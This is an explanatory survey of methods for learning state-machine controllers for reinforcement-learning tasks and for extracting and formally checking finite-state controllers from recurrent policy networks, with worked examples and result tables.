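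The policy does not fix how many times the car repeats m₁ and m₂. In a wide gap the car may go through m₁ only once, while in a narrow one it alternates between m₁ and m₂ until there is room. Inala and colleagues therefore expected a policy trained on gaps of 12 to 13.5 metres to manage gaps of 11 to 12 metres. Theirs did, but later re-runs of the method were much less successful. The policy is also easy to adjust by hand, for instance by lowering the two distance thresholds so that the car uses more of the gap.

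### Why memory helps when nothing is hidden

In an MDP, a policy that sees the full state doesn't strictly need memory, because the state contains everything that matters for the future. But the best memoryless policy may be complicated. Halfway along the parking gap, the car may be on a forward leg or a backward leg. A memoryless policy would have to infer the right direction from the car's exact position and heading and the size of the gap, and the boundary between "forward" and "backward" could have an awkward shape. A controller that remembers its current mode needs only one distance threshold for each change of direction. Memory helps in the same way with walking or swimming, where the right movement depends on how far the current stride or stroke has progressed.

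Neural policies benefit from this information too. Inala and colleagues' neural network for the parking task performed well in training only after they added the previous time step's observations to its input. Rajabpour and colleagues point out that the memory could also be kept outside the controller. If the observation included the car's last action, an ordinary decision tree could represent the back-and-forth manoeuvre, since the last action shows which leg the car is on.

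Some state machines have modes but hardly use them as memory. For the pendulum, a single link that a motor must swing upright, Inala and colleagues obtained a two-mode policy that could be written as a single if-statement, since it applies positive torque when the angular velocity is zero or more and negative torque otherwise.

### The closed loop as a hybrid automaton

Modes also give the closed loop the form of a hybrid automaton, which engineers have studied since the 1990s. A hybrid automaton models a system that changes continuously according to differential equations and occasionally jumps from one set of equations to another. In a room with a thermostat, for example, the temperature follows one equation while the heater is on and another while it is off, and the change happens at a threshold.

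The parking car fits this description. In their simplest form, its equations of motion are

ẋ = v cos θ,  ẏ = v sin θ,  θ̇ = (v/L) tan ψ,

where v is the speed, ψ the steering angle and L the distance between the axles. Each mode fixes v and ψ, and so selects one set of equations. The heading changes at a rate of 0.88/L in m₁, 0.18/L in m₂ and −0.58/L in m₃. The first two rates have the same sign, which confirms that the car keeps turning left whether it drives forward or backward. Because the closed loop has this form, existing solvers for hybrid systems can analyse it, and one of them later proved a limited safety property of this policy.

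### Why standard methods fail

Inala and colleagues tested whether a numerical optimiser could directly find a state machine's few parameters. They replaced each discrete choice in the grammar, such as which sensor to test, with continuous weights that sum to one. They ran the optimiser in ten parallel threads for up to two hours, restarting from random values whenever it stalled. On most tasks, the resulting controllers performed poorly even in training. They did better on mountain car, where a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. There they reached the goal almost exactly in training, with an average error of 0.006, but the error rose to 2.18 with a weaker engine.

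State machines are difficult to learn because their parts are useful only in combination. Suppose the parking policy has a good forward mode, but never switches to the second mode. Changing the speed in the second mode then has no effect on the reward, so nothing guides the optimiser towards making that mode reverse. If the policy does switch but the second mode also drives forward, the car hits the car in front, and the optimiser may learn to avoid switching. Making the switches probabilistic smooths the jumps in the reward but, according to Inala and colleagues, doesn't remove these local optima.

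Another problem with imitating a neural oracle, as VIPER does for trees, is that the oracle supplies only state-action pairs. Learning a state machine also requires knowing where one mode ends and the next begins. A network may change its steering a little at every time step, leaving no such boundaries in its runs.

### Adaptive teaching

Inala and colleagues train state machine controllers with a method they named adaptive teaching. A teacher finds a good run for each starting state separately. A student, which is the state machine, then learns the rule that best accounts for all of these runs. Next, the teacher searches for runs that are still good but closer to what the student does, and the cycle repeats.

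The method follows from a single objective. During learning the policy π is random, so let p(τ | π) be the probability that it produces the run τ, and let R(τ) be the reward of that run. The aim is to maximise

ℓ(π) = log E[e^(λR(τ))],

where the average is over runs of π. The highest possible reward is zero, for a run that stays safe and ends at the goal. In the experiments λ was 100, so a perfect run counts as 1, a run with reward −0.01 counts as 0.37, and a run with reward −0.1 counts as only 0.00005. The objective is therefore close to the logarithm of the probability of a nearly perfect run.

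An untrained policy almost never produces such a run, so sampling from it is of little use. Instead, one can draw runs from some other distribution q and correct for the difference:

ℓ(π) = log E_q[e^(λR(τ)) · p(τ | π) / q(τ)]
  ≥ E_q[λR(τ) + log p(τ | π) − log q(τ)].

The second line holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). It is a variational lower bound on ℓ(π), so one can increase ℓ(π) by improving the teacher q and the student π in turn.

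Inala and colleagues let q contain just one run for each of K sampled starting states x₁ to x_K. Strictly speaking, this makes log q infinite, but they drop the term because it doesn't depend on which runs the teacher picks. Two steps remain:

- Teacher: for each starting state x_k, find the run τ_k that maximises λR(τ) + log p(τ | π, x_k).
- Student: find the policy π that maximises the sum of log p(τ_k | π, x_k) over all k.

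The second term in the teacher's step makes the teaching adaptive. A driver can often leave a parking spot by first going forward or first backing up, and both runs earn the full reward of zero. If the teacher went forward first from some starting states and backed up first from the rest, a student with a single rule for the first move could not copy both. The second term breaks the tie in favour of the move the student already tends to make. PROPEL also adapts its teacher to the student, but its teacher contains a neural network, whereas this one consists of the same kind of parts as the student.

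Each of the teacher's runs is a list of segments, such as "forward and left for 1.2 seconds, then backward and right for 0.9 seconds". Each segment has a fixed duration and an action function from the student's grammar. The list has no switching conditions or loops, so Inala and colleagues call it a loop-free policy. It works only for its own starting state, but it is much easier to optimise than a state machine.

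Gradient methods need durations that can change smoothly, but a count of time steps changes only in whole numbers. The teacher therefore fixes the number of steps in each segment and adjusts their length. With 20 steps per segment, for example, lengthening each step from 0.05 to 0.06 seconds extends the segment from 1 to 1.2 seconds. An upper limit on the step length keeps the simulation accurate.

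Calculating p(τ | π, x_k) exactly is too hard because a state machine can produce an unlimited number of runs. The teacher approximates it by sampling runs from the current student, ranking them by their probability times e^(λR), and keeping the top ten. It then uses gradients to find a high-reward run whose parameters are close to those of the ten samples. Keeping more than ten samples didn't reduce the number of rounds.

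While it learns, the student has a normal distribution for each parameter instead of a single number. It draws new values every time it enters a mode and keeps them until it leaves that mode. The final policy is deterministic.

To fit these distributions, one would like to know which mode produced each segment of the teacher's runs, but the runs don't contain this information. With ten runs of ten segments each and four modes, there are 4¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, or about 10⁶⁰. Inala and colleagues avoid checking them all by using expectation maximisation, a standard method for data with a hidden part. It alternates between two steps:

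1. Hold the state machine fixed and calculate the probability that each segment came from each mode. A mode gets a high probability if its action function is likely to produce the segment's action and its switching conditions are likely to end the segment at the right time.
2. Hold these probabilities fixed and refit the state machine.

For the action functions, the second step is a weighted average. Suppose three segments have speeds of 2.0, 2.4 and −1.5, and their probabilities of belonging to the forward mode are 1, 0.65 and 0. The mode's new average speed is (2.0 + 0.65 × 2.4)/1.65, or about 2.16.

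Switching conditions are harder to learn because the method must also choose which observations to test. A good condition for moving from m₁ to m₂ becomes true when an m₁ segment ends and an m₂ segment begins, and not before. Suppose the forward segments in three runs end with the car 0.29, 0.31 and 0.32 metres from the car in front, but at different positions along the road. A threshold on the distance can then match all three endings, unlike a threshold on the position.

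The search treats each condition as a small decision tree whose leaves are "switch" and "don't switch". It starts from a single "switch" leaf. At each step, it tries replacing each leaf with a test of each observation in both directions, finds the best threshold for each test numerically, and keeps the tree that fits the runs best. The search is greedy, so it never revises an earlier choice. To build a tree of N nodes from d observations, it considers N(N − 1)d structures, while the number of possible trees grows exponentially with depth. The parking task has five observations and allows one test per condition, so each switch has only ten candidates.

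Even so, fitting the switching conditions takes the most computation, so the method updates them only once per round, while it updates the segment probabilities and action functions several times. Expectation maximisation can settle on a suboptimal solution, but the next round fits the student to new runs and may find a better one.

### Two rounds with two starting states

Inala and colleagues show how the rewards change over two rounds with two starting states. In the first round, the teacher found a perfect run for each state, with reward 0. The student could not assign every segment of these runs to a single mode with certainty. For example, the third segment of the first run belonged to one mode with probability 0.65 and to another with probability 0.35, so its action influenced the averages of both. The most probable runs of the resulting state machine had rewards of −0.30 and −0.36.

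In the second round, the teacher searched for good runs that resembled this state machine's behaviour, and again found one with reward 0 for each starting state. The student that learned from them scored −0.15 and −0.04. The teacher's runs were no better than before, but the student could copy them more closely. For the second starting state, the weight of the student's run in the objective, e^(λR), rose from about 10⁻¹⁶ to 0.018.

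This example suggests that adapting the teacher helps, but Inala and colleagues did not test the method with a teacher that stays fixed after the first round. Their experiments provide stronger evidence that breaking the problem into separate runs helps, since the direct optimiser, which had to find one state machine for many starting states at once, did much worse. The method also isn't reliable. Inala and colleagues trained each policy five times and kept the one that did best in training. When Rajabpour and colleagues repeated the parking task with 30 random seeds, only two of the policies succeeded from all 100 training starts.

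### Few modes and a known model

All eight tasks in the experiments needed only small state machines. The table leaves out the start and end modes. "Depth" is the number of levels of tests allowed in a switching condition.

| Task | Modes | Action functions | Depth | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 3 | constant | 1 | 2 |
| Quadcopter, obstacles visible | 2 | proportional | 1 | 13 |
| Quadcopter, obstacles hidden | 2 | proportional | 1 | 4 |
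| Pendulum | 2 | constant | 2 | 3 |
| Cart-pole | 2 | constant | 2 | 8 |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | 2 | constant | 2 | 10 |
| Mountain car | 2 | constant | 1 | 4 |
| Swimmer | 4 | proportional | 2 | 2 |

Learning with ten threads took about 20 minutes or less for six of these tasks, and up to about two hours for the swimmer and the quadcopter task with visible obstacles.

Inala and colleagues did not try to learn larger machines, which they expect would need different algorithms. With k modes there are k(k − 1) possible switches, and each can be present or absent. That gives 4 structures for two modes, 64 for three, 4,096 for four and about 10²⁷ for ten, without counting the possible conditions for each switch. The researchers warn that finding the right structure could take an exponential amount of training data.

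The method also needs a model of the environment, because the teacher uses the equations of motion to simulate its runs and calculate how each parameter affects the outcome. These equations must be deterministic, since a timed plan is of little use when the same actions can lead to different places. The parcel robot from the first section, whose wheels slip on one move in ten, would complete nine moves to the right in exactly nine steps only 39% of the time. The finished state machine would handle slipping by waiting for the "right end" signal, but the teacher's plans include no such signal.

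Adaptive teaching has an advantage over the neural policies in the same experiments because it uses a model of this kind, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't need. Inala and colleagues suggest learning the model from data when it is unknown, or replacing the teacher's optimiser with one that needs no model.

### Modes that are programs

Lin, Lee and colleagues (2023) set out to remove two of these limits in *Program Machine Policy*. They objected that Inala and colleagues' modes can contain only constant or proportional actions, and that an accurate model is often hard to obtain. In their Program Machine Policy (POMP), each mode is a whole program in the language of Karel, the grid robot on which LEAPS was tested. For example, a mode might contain a loop that climbs a staircase. A neural network chooses which program to run next.

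POMP reuses the map of programs from LEAPS, in which programs that behave alike are close together, and searches it for one mode at a time. Repeatedly searching for the program with the highest reward would tend to produce near-copies, so POMP multiplies each candidate's reward by a diversity factor, sigmoid(−c), where c is the candidate's similarity to the most similar program already chosen. This factor is 0.27 for a program that points in the same direction on the map as an earlier one (c = 1) and 0.50 for an unrelated program (c = 0).

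The chosen programs must also work well one after another. To test this, the search puts each candidate into random sequences with the programs already chosen, runs the sequences, and averages the rewards. A program that picks up markers but leaves the robot stuck in a corner will score badly, because the programs that run after it yield no reward.

Once the set of programs is complete, reinforcement learning trains the network that switches between them. The network takes the current mode and the state of the grid as input and outputs a probability for each possible next mode, including one that ends the run. The chosen program runs until it finishes or has taken 200 actions, and then the network chooses again. The parking policy, by contrast, can switch at any time step.

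Lin and colleagues tested POMP on five new Karel tasks that take more than 3,000 steps. They used three modes for three of the tasks and five modes for the other two. The table gives the average reward over five random seeds.

| Method | Seesaw | Up-N-Down | Farmer | Inf-DoorKey | Inf-Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMP | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Same programs, random switching | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
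| Single actions as modes, learned switching | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Neural policy (PPO) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| LEAPS | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Random switching between the same programs performed very poorly, so much of the performance must come from the neural switching. But a learned switch between single actions also failed completely on Seesaw and Up-N-Down, so the programs were just as necessary on those tasks. Testing programs in sequence mattered most on Farmer, where the score fell from 0.62 to 0.03 without it. The neural policy came close to POMP on Inf-Harvester, and neural policies beat POMP on two shorter tasks, 0.89 to 0.62 and 0.67 to 0.36.

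Lin and colleagues also made Farmer and Inf-Harvester up to 16 times longer, for runs of up to 48,000 steps, without further training. POMP's performance fell less than the other methods' did.

POMP is less interpretable than an ordinary state machine because a neural network decides when to change modes. One can read what the robot does in each mode, but not why it switches. To make the switching readable, Lin and colleagues extract a state machine from the trained network, using a method designed for recurrent networks. The network still makes the decisions, so the extracted machine is only a surrogate for it.

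### Learning modes from demonstrations or by gradient descent

Other methods replace the model-based teacher with recorded behaviour. The PLUNDER algorithm, from *Programmatic Imitation Learning from Unlabeled and Noisy Demonstrations* (2023), also uses expectation maximisation. Its demonstrations contain states and noisy observations but no labels for the high-level actions. It infers sequences of labels that fit the current policy, finds a program that matches them as closely as possible, and repeats. This removes the need to plan good runs, but someone has to demonstrate the task.

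*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) applies this idea to robots that act on camera images. It groups the continuous observations into a small alphabet of symbols and uses a recurrent neural network to compress sequences of symbols into phases of the task. It then builds a state machine with an extended version of L*, a classic algorithm that treats two histories as the same state if no later test can tell them apart. The extension is needed because L* requires discrete symbols and an oracle that can answer any question about the target machine, and noisy demonstrations provide neither. Each state of the learned machine specifies a rough action, which a second neural network turns into a precise movement. The state machine therefore shows the robot's plan, but not its exact motions.

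Gradient descent has also become more practical for controllers of this general kind. *SMOSE* (2024) uses backpropagation to train a set of simple controllers and a router that decides which of them should act. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) trains a state machine with soft transitions and gradually pushes them towards definite ones, so that a discrete controller can replace it at the end. In one series of tests, machines were trained on strings of at most five symbols, and some still made no errors on strings of 500, the longest tested. Soft transitions can therefore work in such settings, although Inala and colleagues found them insufficient for their physical control tasks, where the action functions and thresholds must also be learned.

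### State machines designed by language models

The newest methods use large language models to search for the state machine's structure. *LEMCA* (Krishna, Pacelli and Jayaraman, 2026) uses one to design robot controllers that save energy and computing power. A robot crossing an empty hallway, for instance, doesn't need the same sensors and planning as one in a crowd. Each design is a Python program that specifies the modes, the sensors active in each mode, the rules for switching between modes, and the initial mode. The goal is to minimise the expected resources used by sensors and computation while keeping the task reward above a set level.

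The language model proposes changes to earlier designs, and a training procedure tests each new design in simulation. In most of the tasks, this procedure has three stages:

1. Reinforcement learning trains a neural controller for each mode, while the switching rules in the Python program have access to the full state of the simulator.
2. A second set of networks, the monitors, learns to imitate these switches using only the sensors available in each mode.
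3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the controllers to the switches that the monitors actually make.

The language model receives the results, keeps a log of what worked, and revises the designs. For most tasks, the best designs had a cost at least 20% lower than comparable single-mode controllers. When a robot had to drive among moving obstacles, the cost fell by a factor of ten. The design for that task has a "cruise" mode that plans infrequently when no obstacle is in sight, an "alert" mode for when one comes near, and a "panic" mode that uses much more computation when a collision is close.

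Krishna and colleagues also tried Bayesian optimisation on one task, using templates based on the language model's designs. It found controllers with slightly lower objective values but needed about 100 evaluations, and it could not have started without the templates. The language model's main contribution was therefore the structure, the part of the search that grows exponentially with the number of modes. Most of the designs they describe have only two or three modes, so the experiments don't show whether this approach could find a good machine with ten.

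How much of the final controller a person can read depends on the task. In the obstacle task, a conventional planner chooses the movements and the program applies its switching rules directly to the radar readings, so the robot follows the rules as written. In the tasks with learned monitors, the program describes the intended switches, but neural networks carry them out and may switch at the wrong moment.

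*Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026) uses no neural networks in the deployed controller. During development, a language model evolves a program that translates goals, written in a small formal language, into controllers for the game Craftax. Developers then freeze this translator. Given a new goal, it generates a program that a person can inspect and that runs without the language model. The tests use goals with more stages than any in training, so they check for the same kind of generalization that Inala and colleagues wanted from their parking car.

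## How is a controller with memory extracted from a recurrent network and checked?

The parking policy of Inala and colleagues controls a continuous system with known, deterministic equations. In many other planning problems, the environment has finitely many states and changes partly at random, and the agent sees only part of the state. Given a model of such an environment, a computer can calculate the exact average performance of any controller with a small memory, but finding a good controller is much harder. Some researchers therefore train a recurrent neural network, which has memory but is hard to analyze exactly, and then extract a small controller from it.

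### Finite-state controllers

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) defines a finite-state controller as a tuple ⟨N, n₀, δ, η⟩, where N is a finite set of memory nodes and n₀ is the starting node. When the controller is in node n and observes z, the action function δ(a | n, z) gives the probability of taking action a, and the memory update η(n′ | n, z) gives the probability of moving to node n′. The nodes resemble the modes of a state machine policy, but the actions and the changes of node may be random. A table can replace the formulas and thresholds because there are finitely many observations.

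The parcel robot without a load sensor needs two nodes, "outbound" and "returning". In the outbound node it goes right unless it observes "right end", when it goes left and changes to the returning node. The returning node mirrors this. With two nodes and three possible observations, the controller is a table of six rows. In a Moore machine, a common variant, the action depends on the node alone, so a controller may need more nodes for the same behaviour.

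### Controller and environment as a Markov chain

Suppose the environment is in state s and the controller is in node n. The state determines the observation z. The node and the observation determine the probabilities of the next action and the next node, and the model gives the probabilities of the next state. The pair (s, n) therefore contains everything that matters for the future. These pairs form a Markov chain, a random process in which no choices remain, with transition probabilities and rewards

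T(s′, n′ | s, n) = η(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ δ(a | n, z) P(s′ | s, a),
R(s, n) = Σₐ δ(a | n, z) R(s, a).

The expected total reward from a pair onwards is its immediate reward plus the average value of the pairs that can follow:

V(s, n) = R(s, n) + Σ T(s′, n′ | s, n) V(s′, n′),

where the sum runs over all pairs (s′, n′). This gives one linear equation for each pair. If every run eventually reaches a goal state, a computer can solve the equations, and the value of the controller is V(s₀, n₀).

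For example, a robot stands between a shelf and a chute and has to deliver one parcel. It is either "empty" or "holding", but it can't sense which, and observes only whether the parcel has arrived. "Grab" picks up a parcel with probability 0.5, and "drop" releases it into the chute with probability 0.5. Grabbing while holding a parcel, or dropping while empty, has no effect. The robot loses one point per step. A controller with two nodes grabs in node 1, drops in node 2, and switches to the other node after every step.

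| State | Node | Action | Next pair | Expected steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | grab | (holding, 2) or (empty, 2), half each | 6 |
| empty | 2 | drop | (empty, 1) | 7 |
| holding | 1 | grab | (holding, 2) | 4 |
| holding | 2 | drop | delivered or (holding, 1), half each | 3 |

The last column comes from four equations, where E is the expected number of steps. The first two, E(holding, 2) = 1 + ½E(holding, 1) and E(holding, 1) = 1 + E(holding, 2), give 3 and 4. The other two, E(empty, 1) = 1 + ½·3 + ½E(empty, 2) and E(empty, 2) = 1 + E(empty, 1), then give 6 and 7. The robot starts empty in node 1, so it needs 6 steps on average, and the controller's value is −6. With only one node, a robot that always grabs or always drops never finishes. The best one-node controller tosses a coin at every step and takes 8 steps on average.

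The number of equations is at most the number of states times the number of nodes. This is manageable even for large problems, because verification methods for Markov chains scale to billions of states, according to *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021). But no algorithm can find the best controller in every case, because an optimal policy may need infinite memory and the general problem is undecidable. Some planners track the agent's belief, which is the probability of each state it might be in, but the number of possible beliefs grows exponentially with the number of steps. Others search directly for finite-state controllers, but the number of candidates is enormous.

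### The memory of a recurrent network

A recurrent network stores its memory as a list of real numbers, the hidden state h. At each step it computes a new h from the old one and the current observation, then computes the action probabilities from the new h. Because h can take infinitely many values, the pairs (s, h) don't give a finite system of equations.

In practice, researchers estimate the value of such a network by simulation. Hudák and colleagues run 512 simulations in parallel for 600 steps each, which usually yields more than 2,000 complete episodes. That is enough to estimate the average well, but not to detect rare failures reliably. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 episodes has an 82% chance of not appearing in 2,000.

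Existing verifiers can analyse a recurrent network after "unrolling" it, which means turning a fixed number of steps into the layers of an ordinary network. The proof covers only that number of steps, and it has to account for every sequence of observations that could occur in them. Marzari and colleagues point out that an outer bound on the hidden states that can arise in real runs usually includes others that can't, so a verifier may report a counterexample that could never happen.

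### Rounding the hidden state

Researchers have extracted finite machines from recurrent networks since the 1990s, mostly from networks that recognise strings of symbols. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, adapted the idea to controllers. Their method, quantized bottleneck insertion, has five steps:

1. Run the trained network and record its hidden states. Train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress each hidden state into a few units, round each unit to −1, 0 or 1, and reconstruct the original from this code. Do the same for the features that the network computes from each observation.
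2. Insert both autoencoders into the original network, so that its memory and observations have to pass through the rounded codes.
3. If performance drops, train the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
4. Run it again and record every code that occurs and every transition between codes. The result is a Moore machine with finitely many states.
5. Merge states with a standard algorithm that finds the smallest equivalent machine.

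Koul and colleagues first tested the method on artificial tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine, and it recovered that machine in most cases. They then tested it on Atari games. In Pong, the original network scored a perfect 21, and so did a machine with 3 states and 10 observation symbols, which had 373 states before merging.

Extraction worked less well in two games. The score fell from 773 to 423 at best in Breakout, and from 1,820 to 1,430 in Space Invaders. Koul and colleagues traced the loss to rare situations that the autoencoders reconstructed badly. In Breakout, for instance, the player must press the fire button after clearing the first board. This moment is a tiny part of the training data, but half the score depends on it. The extracted controller didn't press the button, so it waited until the game timed out.

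The states of the small machines are also hard to interpret. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that merging puts game situations that look quite different to a person into the same state. They went back to the unmerged machines and removed branches to see which ones mattered. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every branch that depended on the screen without lowering the score, which left a fixed list of actions. This works because these versions of the games are deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same result. The cart-pole controller, by contrast, kept two points at which the observation determined what happened next.

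Koul and colleagues left formal analysis of their machines for later work. Their table of states is not a complete controller, because a neural network still has to translate each screen into one of the symbols.

### Extraction guided by a specification

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) combine extraction with an exact check in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*. They start from a known POMDP with discrete observations, so they don't need a second autoencoder. They write the specification in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "avoid all obstacles until you reach the target". The controller must satisfy this specification with at least a given probability.

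Rounding the hidden state with B units allows up to 3ᴮ memory nodes, or 27 for three units. The extracted controller is then joined to the POMDP, and PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models, calculates the probability of success from every pair of POMDP state and memory node. If the controller fails, the pairs critical to the failure serve as a counterexample.

This can happen either because the network has not learned what to do there, or because it has but the extracted controller has too few nodes to reproduce it. Carr and colleagues distinguish the two causes by the average entropy of the action probabilities at the critical pairs. Entropy is 0 if one action is certain and 1 if all are equally likely. A high average suggests the network has not learned what to do, so they retrain it on new runs that start in the critical states. A low average suggests the controller has too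 little memory, so they add units to the code.

In a small example, three states look the same to the agent, which has to reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always goes up reaches it with probability 1/3. The controller's entropy is 0, so the procedure adds memory. A second node lets the controller alternate between up and down, which satisfies the specification.

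On a navigation task with 160,000 states, the method produced a 9-node controller that reached the target without a collision with probability 0.98. PRISM's POMDP planner ran out of memory on a version with 625 states. Carr and colleagues report results within 2% of the optimum, but this holds only for the smaller problems. On a maze with 23 states, the extracted controller had an expected cost of 13.29, compared with 12.04 for an established planner, a gap of about 10%. On a 5-by-5 grid, the gap was 9%.

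The training data may explain part of such gaps. Carr and colleagues solve a simpler version of the task in which the agent sees the full state, then train the recurrent network to imitate this solution from partial observations. An agent that sees the full state never has to act just to find out where it is, so its runs contain no examples of such actions. The later paper generates data from a model that also tracks progress on the specification, and this change raised the probability of success.

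The procedure is sound but not complete, so it may fail to find a satisfactory controller even if one exists.

### Merging histories and fixing the number of nodes

Hudák and colleagues use two other extraction methods in their system, Lexpop. Both need only recorded runs of the network, so they work for any type of network. One is Alergia, a 1994 algorithm for learning probabilistic automata. It arranges all recorded histories in a tree, where histories that begin alike share a branch. It then merges two points in the tree if what follows them is statistically the same.

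In the parcel robot example, the histories "left end, corridor" and "left end, corridor, corridor" are merged by Alergia because the robot moves right after both until it reaches the right end. The history "right end, corridor" stays separate because the robot moves left after it. The two resulting groups correspond to the two nodes of the hand-written controller. Since the network's choices may be random, Alergia needs a statistical test to compare histories. If the network went right in 90 of 100 cases after one history and in 60 of 100 after another, the difference is too large to be chance, so Alergia keeps the histories separate.

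If the network behaves like a finite-state controller, Alergia converges to an equivalent one as the amount of data grows without limit. But users can't easily control how many nodes it produces, and it tends to perform poorly when there are many actions and observations.

The other method, the self-interpretable Gumbel-softmax network (SIG), fixes the maximum number of nodes in advance. It trains a new network to imitate the recorded actions, and this network's memory has to pass through a bottleneck with one unit per node. A bottleneck of ten units allows at most ten nodes, whereas rounding each of the ten units to one of three levels would allow 59,049.

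The difficulty is that choosing one node is a jump, and gradient descent can't work with jumps. Koul and colleagues had dealt with this by rounding in the forward calculation and ignoring the rounding when computing gradients, which makes the gradients inaccurate. SIG replaces the jump with a smooth approximation. If p is the list of scores for the nodes, the memory becomes

y = softmax((p + g)/τ),

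where g is random noise from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution), softmax turns scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and τ is a "temperature" that falls during training. Suppose the nodes should have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the noise happens to be 0.1, 1.0 and −0.3. At τ = 1, y is (0.56, 0.39, 0.05), a blend of nodes. At τ = 0.1 it is (0.97, 0.03, 0.00), which is nearly a definite choice. Over many draws, each node comes out on top as often as its probability requires.

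After training, one extracts the controller by feeding each combination of node and observation into the new network and recording the resulting probabilities for the action and the next node. The new network is then no longer needed.

Both methods are forms of behavioural cloning, so the extracted controller can drift into situations that the network never visited. But the exact check that follows accounts for the full effect of this drift on performance.

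### Lexpop in a single environment

In Lexpop, Hudák and colleagues train a recurrent network, extract a finite-state controller from it and check the controller. Unlike Carr and colleagues, they train the network by reinforcement learning, with PPO. They turn the known model into a fast simulator that runs 256 copies of the environment at once. Training takes about 23 minutes on an ordinary processor. They then record about a million steps of the trained network's behaviour, and extraction takes another two to eight minutes.

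Training uses a different objective from the one being checked. For example, in tasks where the agent only has to reach a target, it receives 40 points for doing so. Training also discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.995 per step, because it broke down without a discount. At that rate, a reward 600 steps ahead counts for 5% of its value. These changes don't affect the check, because Storm, a program similar to PRISM, builds the Markov chain from the extracted controller and the original model, and calculates the original, undiscounted objective.

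Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with SAYNT, a leading planner that combines belief tracking with a search for finite-state controllers. SAYNT had 30 minutes for each problem. The table shows Lexpop's averages over ten runs, leaving out the most extreme results. Higher values are better, and those in the last three rows are probabilities of success.

| Model | States | SAYNT | Network (simulated) | Alergia (nodes) | SIG (3 nodes) |
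|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

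On the five largest models, the controllers that Hudák and colleagues extracted beat SAYNT's in all ten runs, with every extraction method. On intercept-16, a controller with only three memory nodes succeeded with probability 0.99, compared with 0.80 for SAYNT's. SAYNT has to explore a huge number of beliefs, and on the largest models it hardly improved on its first, memoryless policy.

On rocks-16, by contrast, SAYNT did better, with a cost of 36.91 against Lexpop's 48.70, which is about a third higher. Lexpop's weakness there came mainly from training rather than extraction, since the network itself did little better than the controller extracted from it, while SAYNT could make full use of the model. Extraction did matter on maze-10, where the network seemed slightly better than SAYNT but the extracted controllers were not. Hudák and colleagues could not get Carr and colleagues' method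 to run, so they could not compare the two ways of training.

Storm's exact values apply only to the extracted controllers, so someone who deployed the network for its slightly higher score would have only the simulated estimate. The drone controller's success probability is known precisely, but it is only 0.58, so the controller fails in 42% of runs. A controller with only three nodes can also be large. The evade-n17 model has 158,000 observations, so the table that defines its controller can have up to 474,000 rows.

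### When the environment is one of many

All these calculations assume that the model is correct. If the robot's worn gripper picks up a parcel with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5, the two-node controller needs 12 steps on average, not 6. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, weaken this assumption. A hidden-model POMDP is a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transition probabilities and rewards. One of them is the true environment, and it stays the same throughout the run, but the controller isn't told which one it is. The robust value of a controller π is its value in the worst member of the set:

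J(π) = minᵢ Vᵢ(s₀, n₀).

The two-node controller needs 6 steps with a new gripper and 12 with a worn one, so its robust value is −12 if the gripper may be either. A three-node controller that repeats "grab, grab, drop" needs 7 steps with a new gripper and 11.3 with a worn one. It is slower with a new gripper but has a better robust value, −11.3.

A controller with memory can also infer which environment it is in. In an example from Galesloot and colleagues, an agent must cross a small grid with an obstacle in one of three places, while wind sometimes pushes it south. The agent can only sense whether the obstacle is in its current row. Controllers optimised for one obstacle position hit the obstacle at least once on average when it is in one of the other positions. A robust controller with two nodes uses its memory to infer where the obstacle is, and its expected number of collisions is at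 most 0.02 in all three environments.

Calculating the robust value by brute force would require a separate Markov chain for every environment, and a set can contain thousands of environments. The tool PAYNT reduces the work by merging transitions that several environments share, so it can analyse many environments together. It returns the exact robust value and an environment in which the controller does worst.

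The rfPG algorithm, developed by Galesloot and colleagues, finds the worst environment for the current controller, adjusts the controller's probabilities by gradient ascent to do better there, and repeats. An adjustment that helps in one environment may hurt in another, so the algorithm keeps the best controller it has found. Each gradient requires a calculation over the whole state space, which is very slow for large models.

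The robust version of Lexpop uses the same kind of worst-case search but trains a network on simulations instead:

1. Train the recurrent network on a few randomly chosen environments, usually six.
2. Extract a finite-state controller.
3. Use PAYNT to find the environment in which this controller does worst, along with its robust value.
4. Add that environment to the training set, continue training the same network, and go back to step 2.

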